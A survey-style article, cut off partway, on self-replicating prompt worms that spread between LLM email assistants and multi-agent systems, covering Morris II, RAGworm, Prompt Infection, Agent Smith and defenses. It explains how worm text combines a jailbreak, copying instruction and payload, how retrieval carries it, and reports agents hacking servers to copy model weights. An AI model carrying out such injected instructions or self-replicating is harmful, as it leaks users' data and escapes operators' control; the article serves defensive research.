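# Self-replicating adversarial prompts and the detection of replication in agent outputs

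## What a self-replicating prompt is

A self-replicating prompt is a piece of text that makes a language model carry out an attacker's task and repeat the text in its output. Another model that reads the output may then do the same and pass the text to a third. Text that passes between applications this way is called a prompt worm, after the computer worms that have spread over the internet since the Morris worm of 1988. The attacker only needs to send a message that a language model will read, and does not need to alter a model or run a program on anybody's computer.

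Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that prompts could work as computer worms. They thought email programs with a built-in language model were especially suitable because these programs both read and send mail. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a prompt worm in the laboratory, named it Morris II and wrote a formal definition.

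### How an assistant assembles its input

A language model receives a single stretch of text and continues it. An assistant is ordinary software around the model that assembles a new input for each request. An agent, which is a program that lets a model take actions of its own, such as searching files or sending messages, does the same. According to *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent's input usually includes the user's prompts, the interaction history, the model's tool calls and their results. Developers also add standing instructions.

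Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short, which adds stored documents to the model's input. The assistant keeps the user's documents in a database, and an embedding algorithm computes a vector for each document, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents its content. When a request q arrives, the assistant computes a vector for q and compares it with the stored vectors, often by the cosine of the angle between them. It then places the k documents with the highest scores, d₁ to dₖ, in the model's input together with q. In the email assistant that Cohen and colleagues wrote for their tests, the input for a reply began with a sentence that gave the model the role of an email assistant, followed by the k old emails, an instruction to use them as context, and the new email.

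The model therefore reads the developer's instruction, the user's request and a stranger's old email as one sequence of ordinary language. If the email contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it. Greshake and colleagues named this attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides an instruction in material that a model reads during a legitimate task, without typing anything into the victim's assistant.

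Older systems have had the same weakness. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection to an attack on older telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Moving the control signals to a separate channel fixed this, but a prompt has no such channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) gives the same root cause and contrasts it with traditional software, which keeps code and data strictly apart.

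Developers try to mark the difference by putting delimiters around retrieved text, labeling each passage with its source, or warning the model not to obey what it finds there. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful engineering but says they don't create a hard boundary. The marks are part of the text, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them.

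A model can have information about which passages are instructions and still follow an injected one. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and could recover a passage's role even after its content and format had changed. Injections still hijacked some of the agent runs they studied. Other injections fail, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of detectors that read such internal signals, counts an attack as successful only when the model's response materially follows the attacker's instruction. The distinction between reading an instruction and following it matters for a prompt worm, because a model that reads the worm text but ignores it does not pass it on.

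### The three parts

Cohen and colleagues divide a self-replicating prompt, or worm text, into three parts. The first, j, is a jailbreak, text that gets a model to follow instructions it would otherwise refuse or ignore. The second, r, is an instruction to copy the input into the output. The third, m, is the harmful task, such as collecting private details from the other emails in the input and appending them to the reply.

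Their condition says, in words, that a model which receives j, r and m among harmless text returns j, r and m among other harmless text, along with the result of the task. In symbols, with G for the model and ‖ for "followed by":

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

Here pre and suf are the harmless text before and after the worm text, such as a greeting and a signature, and p₂ is what the task produced. (Cohen and colleagues call p the payload, a word that other papers use for the harmful task or for the whole worm text.) The output has the form that the input needed, so a second model can take it as its own input. After n − 1 such passes the output is

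preₙ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ pₙ ‖ sufₙ

Only j, r and m stay the same from one agent to the next. The harmless text and the result change because each agent answers a different email and searches different records.

The text is an ordinary indirect prompt injection if it lacks r, doing its damage once, and it spreads but does nothing else if it lacks m. Cohen and colleagues regard j as the only part that is hard to supply, and note that many texts could serve as j and many tasks as m. A defender therefore cannot rely on a list of forbidden strings to catch the next worm.

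The arrow in the formula describes a successful run, which is not guaranteed because models pick their words partly at random. The same input can yield a copy on one occasion and none on another. The formula also shows j, r and m returning unchanged, and when Cohen and colleagues measured replication, they counted only outputs that contained the identical string. They acknowledged that this gives a lower bound, because a modified string can produce the same behaviour. An output that makes later agents carry out the injected procedure is a functional copy, whatever its wording. A program that searches for repeated text can miss a functional copy that the model has reworded.

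### A harmless procedure followed through three agents

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) replaced the harmful task with arithmetic. The procedure amounts to "add seven to the ticket number and pass this procedure on". Each agent is an email assistant that reads nine invented background emails, a stored record containing the procedure, and a new message that gives a ticket number and asks for confirmation of a meeting. The user has asked only for the confirmation, so a sum in the reply shows that the agent took an instruction from the stored record.

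In one of Xiao's chains, the first agent received ticket 107588. It wrote the confirmation, added a line with the number 107595 and included the procedure in its reply. Xiao then gave that reply to a second agent as its tenth record, with a new ticket, 107605. The second agent saw only the first agent's version of the text, not the original, and produced 107612. The third agent read the second agent's reply, received ticket 107622 and produced 107629. Each passage from an infected agent to another is called a hop, so the worm text had made two hops.

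In the formula's terms, the sentence that introduces the procedure corresponds to j, the order to pass it on to r, adding seven to m, and the sums to the successive values of p. Simply repeating the previous reply cannot explain the results, because each step had a new ticket and the previous sum would have been wrong for it.

An agent may also follow only one of the two instructions. If it passes the procedure on without doing the sum, it spreads the prompt without showing its effect. If it does the sum but leaves the procedure out, the chain stops there. Xiao therefore counts the first agent's output as functional only if the second and third agents both produce the correct new sum.

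### Which applications can become hosts

A text that satisfies the definition still needs somewhere to spread. Cohen and colleagues list four properties that put an application at risk:

1. It accepts input from outside. Anyone who knows the address can put text in front of an email assistant.
2. It stores new material automatically. The worm text then stays in the database after the user has read the first message and forgotten it.
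3. It exchanges messages with the same application on other people's machines.
4. It writes those messages from retrieved material, which gives the stored text a way out again.

The attacker sends an email, and the recipient's assistant stores it in its database. The email may stay there for days before the recipient asks for a draft on some subject and retrieval selects it as one of the k most similar documents. The model reads it along with the others, performs the task and writes a draft that contains the worm text. The recipient sends the draft to a colleague, whose assistant also stores it.

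In this design, the worm text affects only what the model writes. The user and the mail program determine the address, so the worm spreads through whatever correspondence people already have. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, the embedding algorithm or the contents of the database. Cohen and colleagues judged in 2024 that the email assistants in Microsoft Copilot and in Gemini for Google Workspace had all four properties, though they ran experiments only on their own application.

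The list describes assistants that work by retrieval, but the threat is broader. Greshake and colleagues had already mentioned another route, in which the model in one application writes an injection into a memory that other applications share. In Xiao's relay, the experimenter places each reply directly in the next agent's input, with no automatic storage or search. In all of these routes, one model's output becomes part of another model's input. Storage and retrieval are one way for that to happen, but they add a point at which the worm can fail, because an infected email can't spread the worm if the search never selects it.

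### Other things that people call AI worms

Researchers and journalists use "AI worm" for two further threats, which work quite differently.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a program that breaks into computers. It uses a language model to examine each machine and devise an attack on it, then installs a copy of itself there and starts again. On an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days. Unlike this program, which is software that spreads through security holes and uses a model as the attacker's tool, a prompt worm is text that spreads through ordinary messages and relies on the victim's own model to do the work. Guan and colleagues cite self-replicating prompts as separate, earlier research.

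In the other threat, a model copies model weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, which anyone with a suitable computer can use to run the model. RepliBench, a set of tests for this ability by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides it into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on other computers and staying there for long periods. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into vulnerable servers and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts using the weights of Qwen, a different model.

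In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on what it calls weight-based replicators. CBS News, in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, called the replicators "AI worms", a name that others give to prompt worms. The experiments were more limited than the headline suggests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a very large model on a separate server directed the copying and installed a much smaller model on the target machines.

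Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates hidden behaviour in a model's weights, dormant instructions in its memory or documents, self-replicating prompts that hijack a clean model as it runs, and executable malware. All four can leave the same record of harmful actions, but each requires different evidence and a different remedy. A prompt worm in an email database belongs partly to the second and third of these classes, because the model is clean but the stored text takes effect again whenever retrieval selects it. Replacing the model would not remove the worm, so somebody has to find the stored text and delete it.

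### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each output a score, which should be higher when the output is more likely to carry a worm. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector raises an alert whenever a score reaches or exceeds it. Suppose that a tester runs a detector on 20 outputs that carry a worm and 200 that are harmless:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output carries a worm | 16 | 4 | 20 |
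| Output is harmless | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Recall, which papers often call the true-positive rate, is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 16/20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, here 10/200, or 5%. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never increase it, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms will usually miss more worms.

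Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so it does not depend on how common worms are, but the operator's workload does. In a company with the same 20 worm outputs among 20,000 harmless ones, this detector would raise 16 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of injection detectors for agents, therefore advises testers to fix a low false-alarm rate first and report how much the detector catches at that setting. Accuracy at a default threshold, on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, gives little information about either kind of error.

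The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random worm output scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. If two worm outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the worm output scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC measures only ranking, it can be perfect even when a badly chosen threshold makes the detector useless. If every harmless output scores 0.6 and every worm output scores 0.8, the AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags everything.

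All these figures also depend on what the tester counts as a real case of replication. One tester may count only exact copies of the worm text, while another counts every output that makes later agents act on that text. The two can then report different recall for the same detector on the same outputs.

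## Worms that spread through email assistants

Greshake and colleagues built a small demonstration of a prompt worm in 2023. They gave a language model commands for reading and writing email, then fed it a message asking the reader to send the same instruction to every contact. The model requested the contact list and composed an email containing the full message to each of the three people on it. The mail system was a mock-up, so the demonstration could not measure how often such a message would reach a model in an ordinary mailbox or how many mailboxes it would spread to.

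Cohen and colleagues studied both questions in a project with three main versions. In March 2024 they tested Morris II on emails from one author's own account, with worms carried by text and by an image. In the January 2025 revision they dropped the image and used the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees. Researchers have used Enron's emails since the American energy company went bankrupt in 2001. In the third version, which appeared at the 2025 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), they call the worm RAGworm.

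### One infection from start to finish

The attacker sends an employee an email with a few ordinary sentences followed by the worm text. The attacker and the employee may exchange more emails, and the employee's assistant stores the whole correspondence. When a colleague later writes about something else, the assistant retrieves that correspondence as context for drafting a reply, and the model carries out the instructions in the worm text.

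Cohen and colleagues print one draft from this process. It begins with a normal answer about the December gas price, followed by the worm text, word for word, and then a numbered list of private details from other emails, including the sender's personnel number and the names of payroll contacts. If the employee sends such a draft, the colleague's mail program stores it, and the colleague's assistant is infected too.

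The worm text can also spread when the employee starts a new email, because the assistant runs the same kind of search when given a subject line to write about or a short draft to expand. Either way, nothing spreads until the employee needs an email, so Cohen and colleagues describe the propagation as passive.

They also call the attack "zero-click". Matsuoka explains that the term means only that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The application must still store the email, retrieve it and give it to a model.

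### The first tests

To test the text worm of March 2024, Cohen and colleagues used the last 25 emails that one of them had received and the last 25 he had sent. They removed one received email at a time, put the infected email in the database with the other 49, and had the assistant answer the removed email. They varied k, the number of retrieved emails in the model's input, from 5 to 50, and ran the test with Gemini Pro and GPT-4.

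The results for Gemini Pro show two effects that work against each other:

| Emails in the input | How often the search found the infected email | How often the model then copied the worm text and leaked data | Emails received per new infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about 10 |

Retrieving more emails (a larger k) gives each stored email a better chance of reaching the model, and at k = 50 the search returned the entire database. But Gemini Pro became less likely to copy the worm text as its input grew, so the worm spread fastest at intermediate values of k. GPT-4 also copied less reliably with longer inputs, though it copied perfectly with 5 to 10 emails. In long inputs, the position of the infected email affected Gemini Pro's copying but not GPT-4's.

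The sample was small, at 25 emails for each value of k, and all of them came from one person's academic account.

### An image as the carrier

The second worm of March 2024 spread through an altered image and needed no database. Cohen and colleagues wrote a mail program that used LLaVA, an openly available model that reads both text and images, to classify each incoming email as "reply", "forward" or "spam". The program then acted on the classification. They slightly changed the pixels of the picture attached to a real shop advertisement that LLaVA had classified as spam. LLaVA then classified the email as "forward", and the program sent it, with the picture, to people whom LLaVA had selected from eight recent emails.

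This attack fits the definition of a self-replicating prompt only loosely, because the mail program makes the copy. The model outputs a decision and some addresses, and the picture travels as an attachment. Cohen and colleagues call this propagation active because each infection triggers the next.

The researchers measured which recipients LLaVA selected, in 80 runs for each of two tests. They did not measure how often the worm spread because they reasoned that a "forward" decision guarantees it. LLaVA chose the senders of the first three emails in its input less than 34% of the time and the senders of the last five more than 50% of the time. In the second test, one of the eight emails contained the same advertisement, as if the user had already received it from someone else. LLaVA did not favour that earlier sender, so the worm would tend to spread to new people.

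The image worm was much harder to make than the text worm. The attacker needed a copy of the victim's model, or a similar enough one that the picture would work on both. When Cohen and colleagues used ten other pictures to force outputs of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), the success rate fell as the outputs got longer.

### The Enron experiment

The most quoted figure about Morris II, that an infected assistant infects another with one email in five, comes from the January 2025 revision. Cohen and colleagues picked 20 Enron employees at random, gave each a database of 50 received and 50 sent emails, and added one infected email to each database. They again wrote the assistant themselves, this time using Gemini 1.5 Flash as its model.

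They tested three ways of writing an email. The assistant replied to each employee's 50 received emails, wrote new emails from the subject lines of the 50 sent ones, and expanded the text of those same sent emails. With 20 employees, this made 1,000 trials of each. In every trial, they excluded the email the assistant was working on from the search, leaving 100 emails, one of them infected.

Each trial received three separate scores of 0 or 1:

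- **Retrieval:** whether the search placed the infected email in the model's input.
- **Replication:** whether the output contained the jailbreak, the copying instruction and the harmful task exactly as they stood in the input.
- **Payload:** whether the output contained at least one piece of private data from the other emails.

Separate scores are useful because different parts of the system cause the failures. The search depends on the embedding algorithm and on what else is in the mailbox, whereas copying depends on the model. A single score could not tell a developer which of them had stopped the worm. To get the overall rate, Cohen and colleagues multiplied the three:

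combined success = retrieval rate × replication rate × payload rate

As an invented example, suppose the search finds the infected email for 24% of drafts, and the model then copies the worm text 95% of the time and leaks data 90% of the time. If copying and leaking are independent, about 20.5% of drafts do both (0.24 × 0.95 × 0.90). If drafts that don't copy the text also tend not to leak data, the true rate is a little higher, up to 21.6%. The 20.5% figure also slightly understates the spread, because a draft that copies the worm text without leaking data can still infect the next assistant.

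With 20 emails in the input, the measured combined rate was about 20% for both replies and expanded drafts. It was lower for new emails written from a subject line. The infected email opened with a description of Enron, and Cohen and colleagues explain that the search found it less often because the subject lines did not contain the company's name.

The leaked data was often wrong. In a further 1,000 runs, Cohen and colleagues had the worm collect only email addresses and compared them with the emails in the input. When the input contained 10 emails, 26% of the addresses the model returned did not appear in any of them. With 100 emails, the share rose to 37%. A common mistake was to make up a plausible address from a person's name.

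### How retrieval limits the worm

Cohen and colleagues tested five 63-word openings in front of the same worm text. When the search returned 70% of the database, the results included the infected email 77.1% of the time if it opened with a description of Enron and 19.5% of the time if it opened with a note of congratulation.

The embedding algorithm made a similar difference. They kept the Enron opening, had the search return 60% of the database, and compared several algorithms:

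| Embedding algorithm | How often the search found the infected email |
|---|---|
| Google Text-Embedding-004 | 57.1% |
| GTE-base | 34.7% |
| GTE-large | 34.0% |
| GTE-small | 19.9% |

The victim's software supplier chooses the algorithm and the attacker has no control over it, so the worm's success depends partly on a design decision the supplier probably made for other reasons.

A search that returns 60% of a database retrieves the average email in it 60% of the time. Even with Google's algorithm, the infected email was retrieved no more often than that, and with the other three it was retrieved much less often. The one-in-five figure is also about average, because each search returned 20 of 100 emails, so an average email would have reached the model for 20% of the drafts. When the infected email did reach the model, the model nearly always followed its instructions.

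A working mailbox may contain 10,000 emails. If the assistant still retrieves 20, an average email reaches the model once in 500 requests, and the 20% rate would fall accordingly. An attacker could do better than average with a message on a subject the victim often writes about, and the search is more likely to retrieve an infected email if the mailbox stores several. But the 20% rate was measured on small databases from which the assistant retrieved a fifth of the contents each time, so the rate for a large mailbox would need to be measured separately.

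### Twenty hops

Cohen and colleagues tested how long the worm text survives by passing it between the assistants of 20 employees, arranged in random order. The first employee's assistant received the infected email in its input and wrote an email on the subject of one of that employee's sent emails. Its output became the infected email for the second employee's assistant, and so on for 20 hops. They repeated this with 50 different orders, which made 1,000 drafts, and tried inputs of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 emails.

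They placed the infected email in the input at every hop, so this test measures copying and leaking but not retrieval. In an office, the worm would make each hop only after a search happened to find the email.

For every input size, the share of outputs that contained both an exact copy of the worm text and leaked data stayed above 90% until the 11th hop. It then fell to between 40% and 80% at the 20th hop, depending on the input size. Gemini Pro had rarely copied the worm text from inputs of 35 or more emails in the March 2024 tests, but the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash still copied it from inputs of 100, so long inputs gave much less protection.

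Cohen and colleagues attribute the later decline to the randomness of the model's output, but randomness explains only part of the decline. If a failed hop ends a chain and every hop has the same chance of failing, a survival rate above 90% at the 11th hop means that each hop succeeds at least 99% of the time. More than 82% of the chains should then survive to the 20th hop. The lowest result was 40%, which with 50 chains is too far below 82% to be chance. The text must have become harder to copy exactly as it travelled, perhaps because small changes or material from earlier emails accumulated.

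The exact-match rule counted a working copy with a single changed word as a failure. Some of the chains that appear to end after the 11th hop may therefore have kept spreading with different wording. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. In March 2024 they had suggested rewording every output as a defence, provided the new wording no longer has the same effect on a model. Exact matching cannot check whether the reworded text still has that effect.

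### Differences between models

Cohen and colleagues repeated the 20-hop test on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 10 emails in the input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the text and leaked data in nearly every run through the 20th hop, by which point Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate had dropped to 64%. These models date from 2024, so their ranking is of historical interest only, but the results show that models of the same generation could differ widely in how long they kept copying the same worm text.

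A jailbreak may also stop working when developers retrain a model. *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* (2024), a companion paper by Cohen and colleagues, lists this as a limitation. Attackers may have to keep replacing the jailbreak, although the paper cites a finding that some stay in use for more than 240 days.

In *Responsible Development of Offensive AI*, Marinelli (2025) tried the attack on a later model. He built an email assistant around Falcon3, an openly available model released in December 2024, and gave it a worm text from the Morris II work. He reports that the attack remained effective, which is evidence that an old worm text could still affect a newer model at least once. However, he gives no success rate or number of trials and does not describe a chain of several assistants, so his result cannot be compared with the 20% or the 20 hops. Cohen and colleagues ran the original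 attack on Enron emails, not on Hillary Clinton's emails as Marinelli writes. They used the Clinton emails only to test their guardrail, which compares a model's output with its input.

### RAGworm and the claim of 20 new victims

In the 2025 CCS paper, RAGworm carries out a wider range of harmful tasks, which include promoting content and propaganda as well as extracting private data. According to the abstract, each infected client infects 20 new ones within the first one to three days, a rate that Cohen and colleagues call super-linear.

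The figure of 20 new infections per client depends on the success rate per email and on how people use email, and the abstract states neither. The January 2025 results allow a rough check. At one success in five emails, an infected client must send about 100 emails to infect 20 others, or about 33 a day if this takes three days. Those emails must reach 20 different uninfected people whose assistants also store and retrieve incoming mail, and users must send the drafts with the worm text still in them. A busy office where everybody has the same assistant might come close to this. In a company where one employee in ten uses it, an infected client would need to send about ten times as many emails, assuming its correspondents are a random selection of the staff. The figure of 20 therefore applies to one set of conditions, and the success rate per email is more useful for estimating spread in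 others.

### What the experiments leave out

In 2024 and January 2025, Cohen and colleagues attacked only software they had written, on their own machines, to avoid releasing a worm. They reported the work to OpenAI and Google before the first version of their paper came out. Google replied on January 30, 2024 that the behaviour was intended, and its AI red team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own systems, later asked for a meeting. In the first version, the researchers predicted that such worms would appear in real products within a few years, perhaps two or three. In August 2026, Matsuoka still described the work as proof that a worm is feasible, not as a record of one spreading on public email systems. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, states that no earlier work had shown a complete self-replicating attack in a production-scale ecosystem.

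The experiments also had no users. Each trial ended when the model produced a draft, on the assumption that somebody would send it. Yet the worm text and the list of private data were visible in the draft, and a person who read it before sending would very likely have noticed them. Cohen and colleagues accept that this limits the worm where people approve each message. They add that people are an unreliable safeguard, and that nobody checks the drafts when an assistant sends email on its own. The 20% is therefore the rate of infected drafts, and the rate of infected emails would be lower wherever users read what they send.

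The stolen data goes to whomever the victim was writing to, not to the attacker, because the worm text cannot change the address. The attacker has no role after the first message. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim of the data theft as embarrassing victims in front of their acquaintances. This version of the worm is poorly suited to espionage or extortion, but its other tasks, such as spreading propaganda or links to fraudulent websites, don't require data to return to the attacker.

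An assistant with more powers could remove this last limit. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated data theft through Google's live Gemini assistant. An email sent to a Gmail account got the assistant to open a web address containing the subject line of another email, which sent that data to a server outside the user's control. The paper also proposed, but did not demonstrate, a worm that could use the same route to collect a victim's contacts and write to them.

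## Infection by messages between agents

Many applications divide a job among several agents. One agent might search the web, a second look things up in a database and a third write the answer, while ordinary software puts each agent's output straight into the next agent's input. A prompt worm can therefore travel from the first agent to the last while the user waits for a single answer. It doesn't have to sit in a mailbox until a search finds it, and nobody has to press "send".

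The worm text also has fewer chances to be copied. A stored email can reach the model again with each new request, but an agent in a pipeline usually reads a message once, and the chain ends if any agent leaves out the worm text. If each agent copies the text 90% of the time, it reaches the fifth agent in about 66% of runs (0.9⁴). The agents also have different jobs, and each reads the text alongside different material. *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack*, a study of agents that exchange messages over many rounds, concludes that the attacker needs a text that agents are very likely to repeat, regardless of what else is in their memory.

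Some multi-agent systems keep one conversation history that all the agents read, so the other agents can still see the worm text even if one agent fails to repeat it. AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, keeps a shared history for group chats. The threat catalogue *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists this history as a carrier of self-replicating prompts.

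### One document and a chain of agents

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested self-replicating prompts in multi-agent systems using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacker hides the worm text in an external document, such as a web page or an email. A user makes an ordinary request that leads the first agent to read the document. That agent follows the hidden instructions and includes them in its output, which the second agent reads, and each later agent repeats the process.

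The worm text gives different tasks to agents with different tools. In the data-theft attack, one agent reads the outside document, a second with access to internal records adds private records to the message, and a third runs code that sends them to the attacker. No single agent could have done this, because the first cannot see the records and the second cannot send them to the attacker.

Unlike Morris II, where only the worm text had to survive each hop, this attack must also preserve the stolen data, because a later agent needs it. The attack also gets the data to the attacker, which Morris II could not do.

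Developers often give each agent only the tools that its job requires, to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that enforcing such limits in a system of six agents stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. In Lee and Tiwari's attack, however, each agent uses only the tools it already has. To stop it, a developer would have to restrict what the agents can do in combination, for example by cutting off the code-running agent's internet access.

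Lee and Tiwari found that self-replicating prompts succeeded more often than injections without the copying instruction in most comparisons. The advantage should be largest when the harmful task needs an agent far from the infected document, since an ordinary injection is enough when the first agent can do the damage alone. The multi-agent systems remained highly vulnerable even when agents did not share all their messages, so keeping conversations private between pairs of agents is not a sufficient defense.

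GPT-4o was not inherently safer than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A more capable model may be better at recognizing an attack, but Lee and Tiwari warn that it is more dangerous once infected because it is better at carrying out multi-step tasks.

The researchers also simulated a small society in which agents met in pairs, talked and stored memories of their conversations. The infection followed the S-shaped curve of many epidemics, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few uninfected agents remained. Retrieval affected the spread because each agent recalled memories partly according to how important a model had rated them, and the worm text could raise its own rating. In the email experiments, by contrast, the search often failed to find the worm text.

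### Marking where a message came from

An agent in a pipeline may have no reliable way to tell whether an instruction came from the user or from another agent. To address this, Lee and Tiwari proposed LLM Tagging, in which the software puts a marker before each agent's output stating that the text comes from another agent. The next model can then treat the message as information rather than as an order from the user.

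The marker gave little protection by itself but substantially reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards against prompt injection. Its weak result alone is unsurprising, because a model can ignore the marker just as it can ignore delimiters and other labels. The marker also identifies only the source of a message, which is not enough to make an instruction suspicious, since agents in a working pipeline routinely have to act on messages from other agents.

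Paul and Nandy moved the check from the model into the software. Each message in their system carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to it. The receiving agent's software verifies the signature and quarantines any unsigned message before the model reads it. The researchers tested the system on six agents that analyzed financial documents, using 50 malicious inputs for each of 14 types of attack. Signing reduced the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Adding three more defenses, including filters at the boundary of each agent, reduced it to 1.2%.

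These figures are weak evidence about self-replicating prompts, because Paul and Nandy measured whether an agent exceeded its permitted role, not whether it passed the attack on. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but the message may still have contained hidden instructions when the agent signed it. An infected agent in Lee and Tiwari's pipeline would send the worm text in a properly signed message, and the next agent would accept the signature. The record of contributors could help investigators trace the infection to its source, but the software would stop the message only if it had a rule against material from that source.

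The tests also used older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and a fixed set of inputs. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defenses may do better.

### An image passed among a million simulated agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, February 2024) appeared eight months before Lee and Tiwari's paper and studied a worm that travels as an image. The agents used LLaVA-1.5, a later version of the model in Morris II's image experiment. Each agent had a personality, a record of its last three conversations and an album of ten images. When the record or album was full, each new item replaced the oldest one.

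In each round, the software divided the agents at random into questioners and answerers and paired them off. A conversation then went as follows:

1. The questioner wrote a short plan for the conversation, and a search of its album selected the image that best matched the plan.
2. The questioner wrote a question about the image and sent both to its partner.
3. The answerer replied in text.
4. The software stored the question and answer in both agents' records, and the image in the answerer's album.

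Gu and colleagues altered an image so that the search would select it whatever the plan was. They also designed it to make the questioner ask a particular harmful question and the answerer give a particular harmful answer. One conversation was then enough to put the image in a second album, where the search would select it again.

Most of the simulations started with the image in a single agent's album. Among 256 agents whose conversations were short and similar, 23% had produced the harmful text at least once by round 8, 94% by round 16 and more than 99% by round 24. When the agents talked at greater length and in character, the image spread a little more slowly, reaching 88–92% by round 16.

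In the best-known result, a simulation of one million agents, almost all of the agents became infected within 27 to 31 rounds. The chart's caption describes a start from one randomly chosen agent, but according to the main text, the researchers put the image in the albums of 1,024 agents to save computation. Starting from one agent would have taken about 45 rounds, which is still very few for a million agents. An infected agent is a questioner in half of the rounds, on average, and can infect one partner each time, so the number of infected agents grows by at most about half per round. Growing from 1 to 1,024 at this rate takes 17 rounds.

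Smaller albums slowed the spread because they dropped the image sooner. When albums held only two images, 44–56% of agents were producing the harmful text in round 16, compared with 78–90% when they held ten. Resizing, flipping or compressing the images at random made the spread less steady but did not stop it. When half of the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP, an image designed for both models still infected nearly all of them. In another test, almost every agent produced a command formatted as a function call, so the harm need not be limited to offensive text.

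Gu and colleagues also tried a written prompt that urged agents to spread harmful content, but it infected none of them. Lee and Tiwari later spread text through agents based on GPT-4o, so the earlier failure may have been due to the particular prompt or to LLaVA-1.5's limited ability to follow long instructions.

### What a text detector would see

In *Agent Smith*, only the image file has to pass from one agent to the next. The model writes only a question or an answer, and the surrounding software copies the file into the next agent's album, much as the mail program forwarded the picture in Morris II's image experiment. A detector that compares an agent's text reply with its text input does not examine the file.

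Such a detector would still have raised alerts in these simulations, because Gu and colleagues used the same string for the harmful question and the harmful answer. They did this for simplicity. If they had used a different string for the answer, the reply could have shared no wording with the question, and the image would have spread as before.

In some failed attacks, Gu and colleagues changed an image only very slightly, and it continued to pass from album to album while most of the agents carrying it stopped producing the harmful text. Some of those agents wrote something similar to the target text or added irrelevant words, which the researchers' exact-match rule did not count. A text detector finds nothing when an agent carrying the image writes a harmless reply, but that agent can still infect others.

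Comparing image files would show that the same picture had reached thousands of albums. However, the software copies every image that an agent sends, so harmless pictures also spread. A detector would need further evidence that this image was dangerous, such as the search always selecting it.

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense that spreads by the same route as the infection. The defender controls only a few agents, each of which uses a language model to judge whether its own answers are malicious. If one is, the agent makes a harmless "cure" image from the infected image or from an ordinary one. The cure scores slightly higher in the search than the infected image, so agents select it instead and pass it on. Wu and colleagues report that the cure works in simulation and give a mathematical condition under which the whole population recovers. But the process starts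 only when a defended agent produces an answer that looks malicious, so an image that spreads without visible effects could escape the defense.

*Cowpox* mainly uses the same simulated society and the same small LLaVA model as *Agent Smith*. Both papers assume that the attacker knows the internal details of the victims' model and search algorithm. This is realistic for openly available models but not for commercial ones whose developers keep the weights private. The two papers therefore show how fast an image can spread under favourable conditions, but not whether it could spread among current commercial agents. In May 2026, *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* still described defenses against such infections as underexplored.

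### Text infections on newer models

More recently, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested texts containing ideas and instructions that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. The researchers used a language model to generate many versions of each text and kept those that spread best.

In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. The researchers put the text in one agent's standing instructions and allowed that agent only to send messages to the others. This skipped the step where an agent reads an infected document, so the experiment measured only what happens after the first infection. Another agent counted as infected if its memory file at the end clearly promoted the idea.

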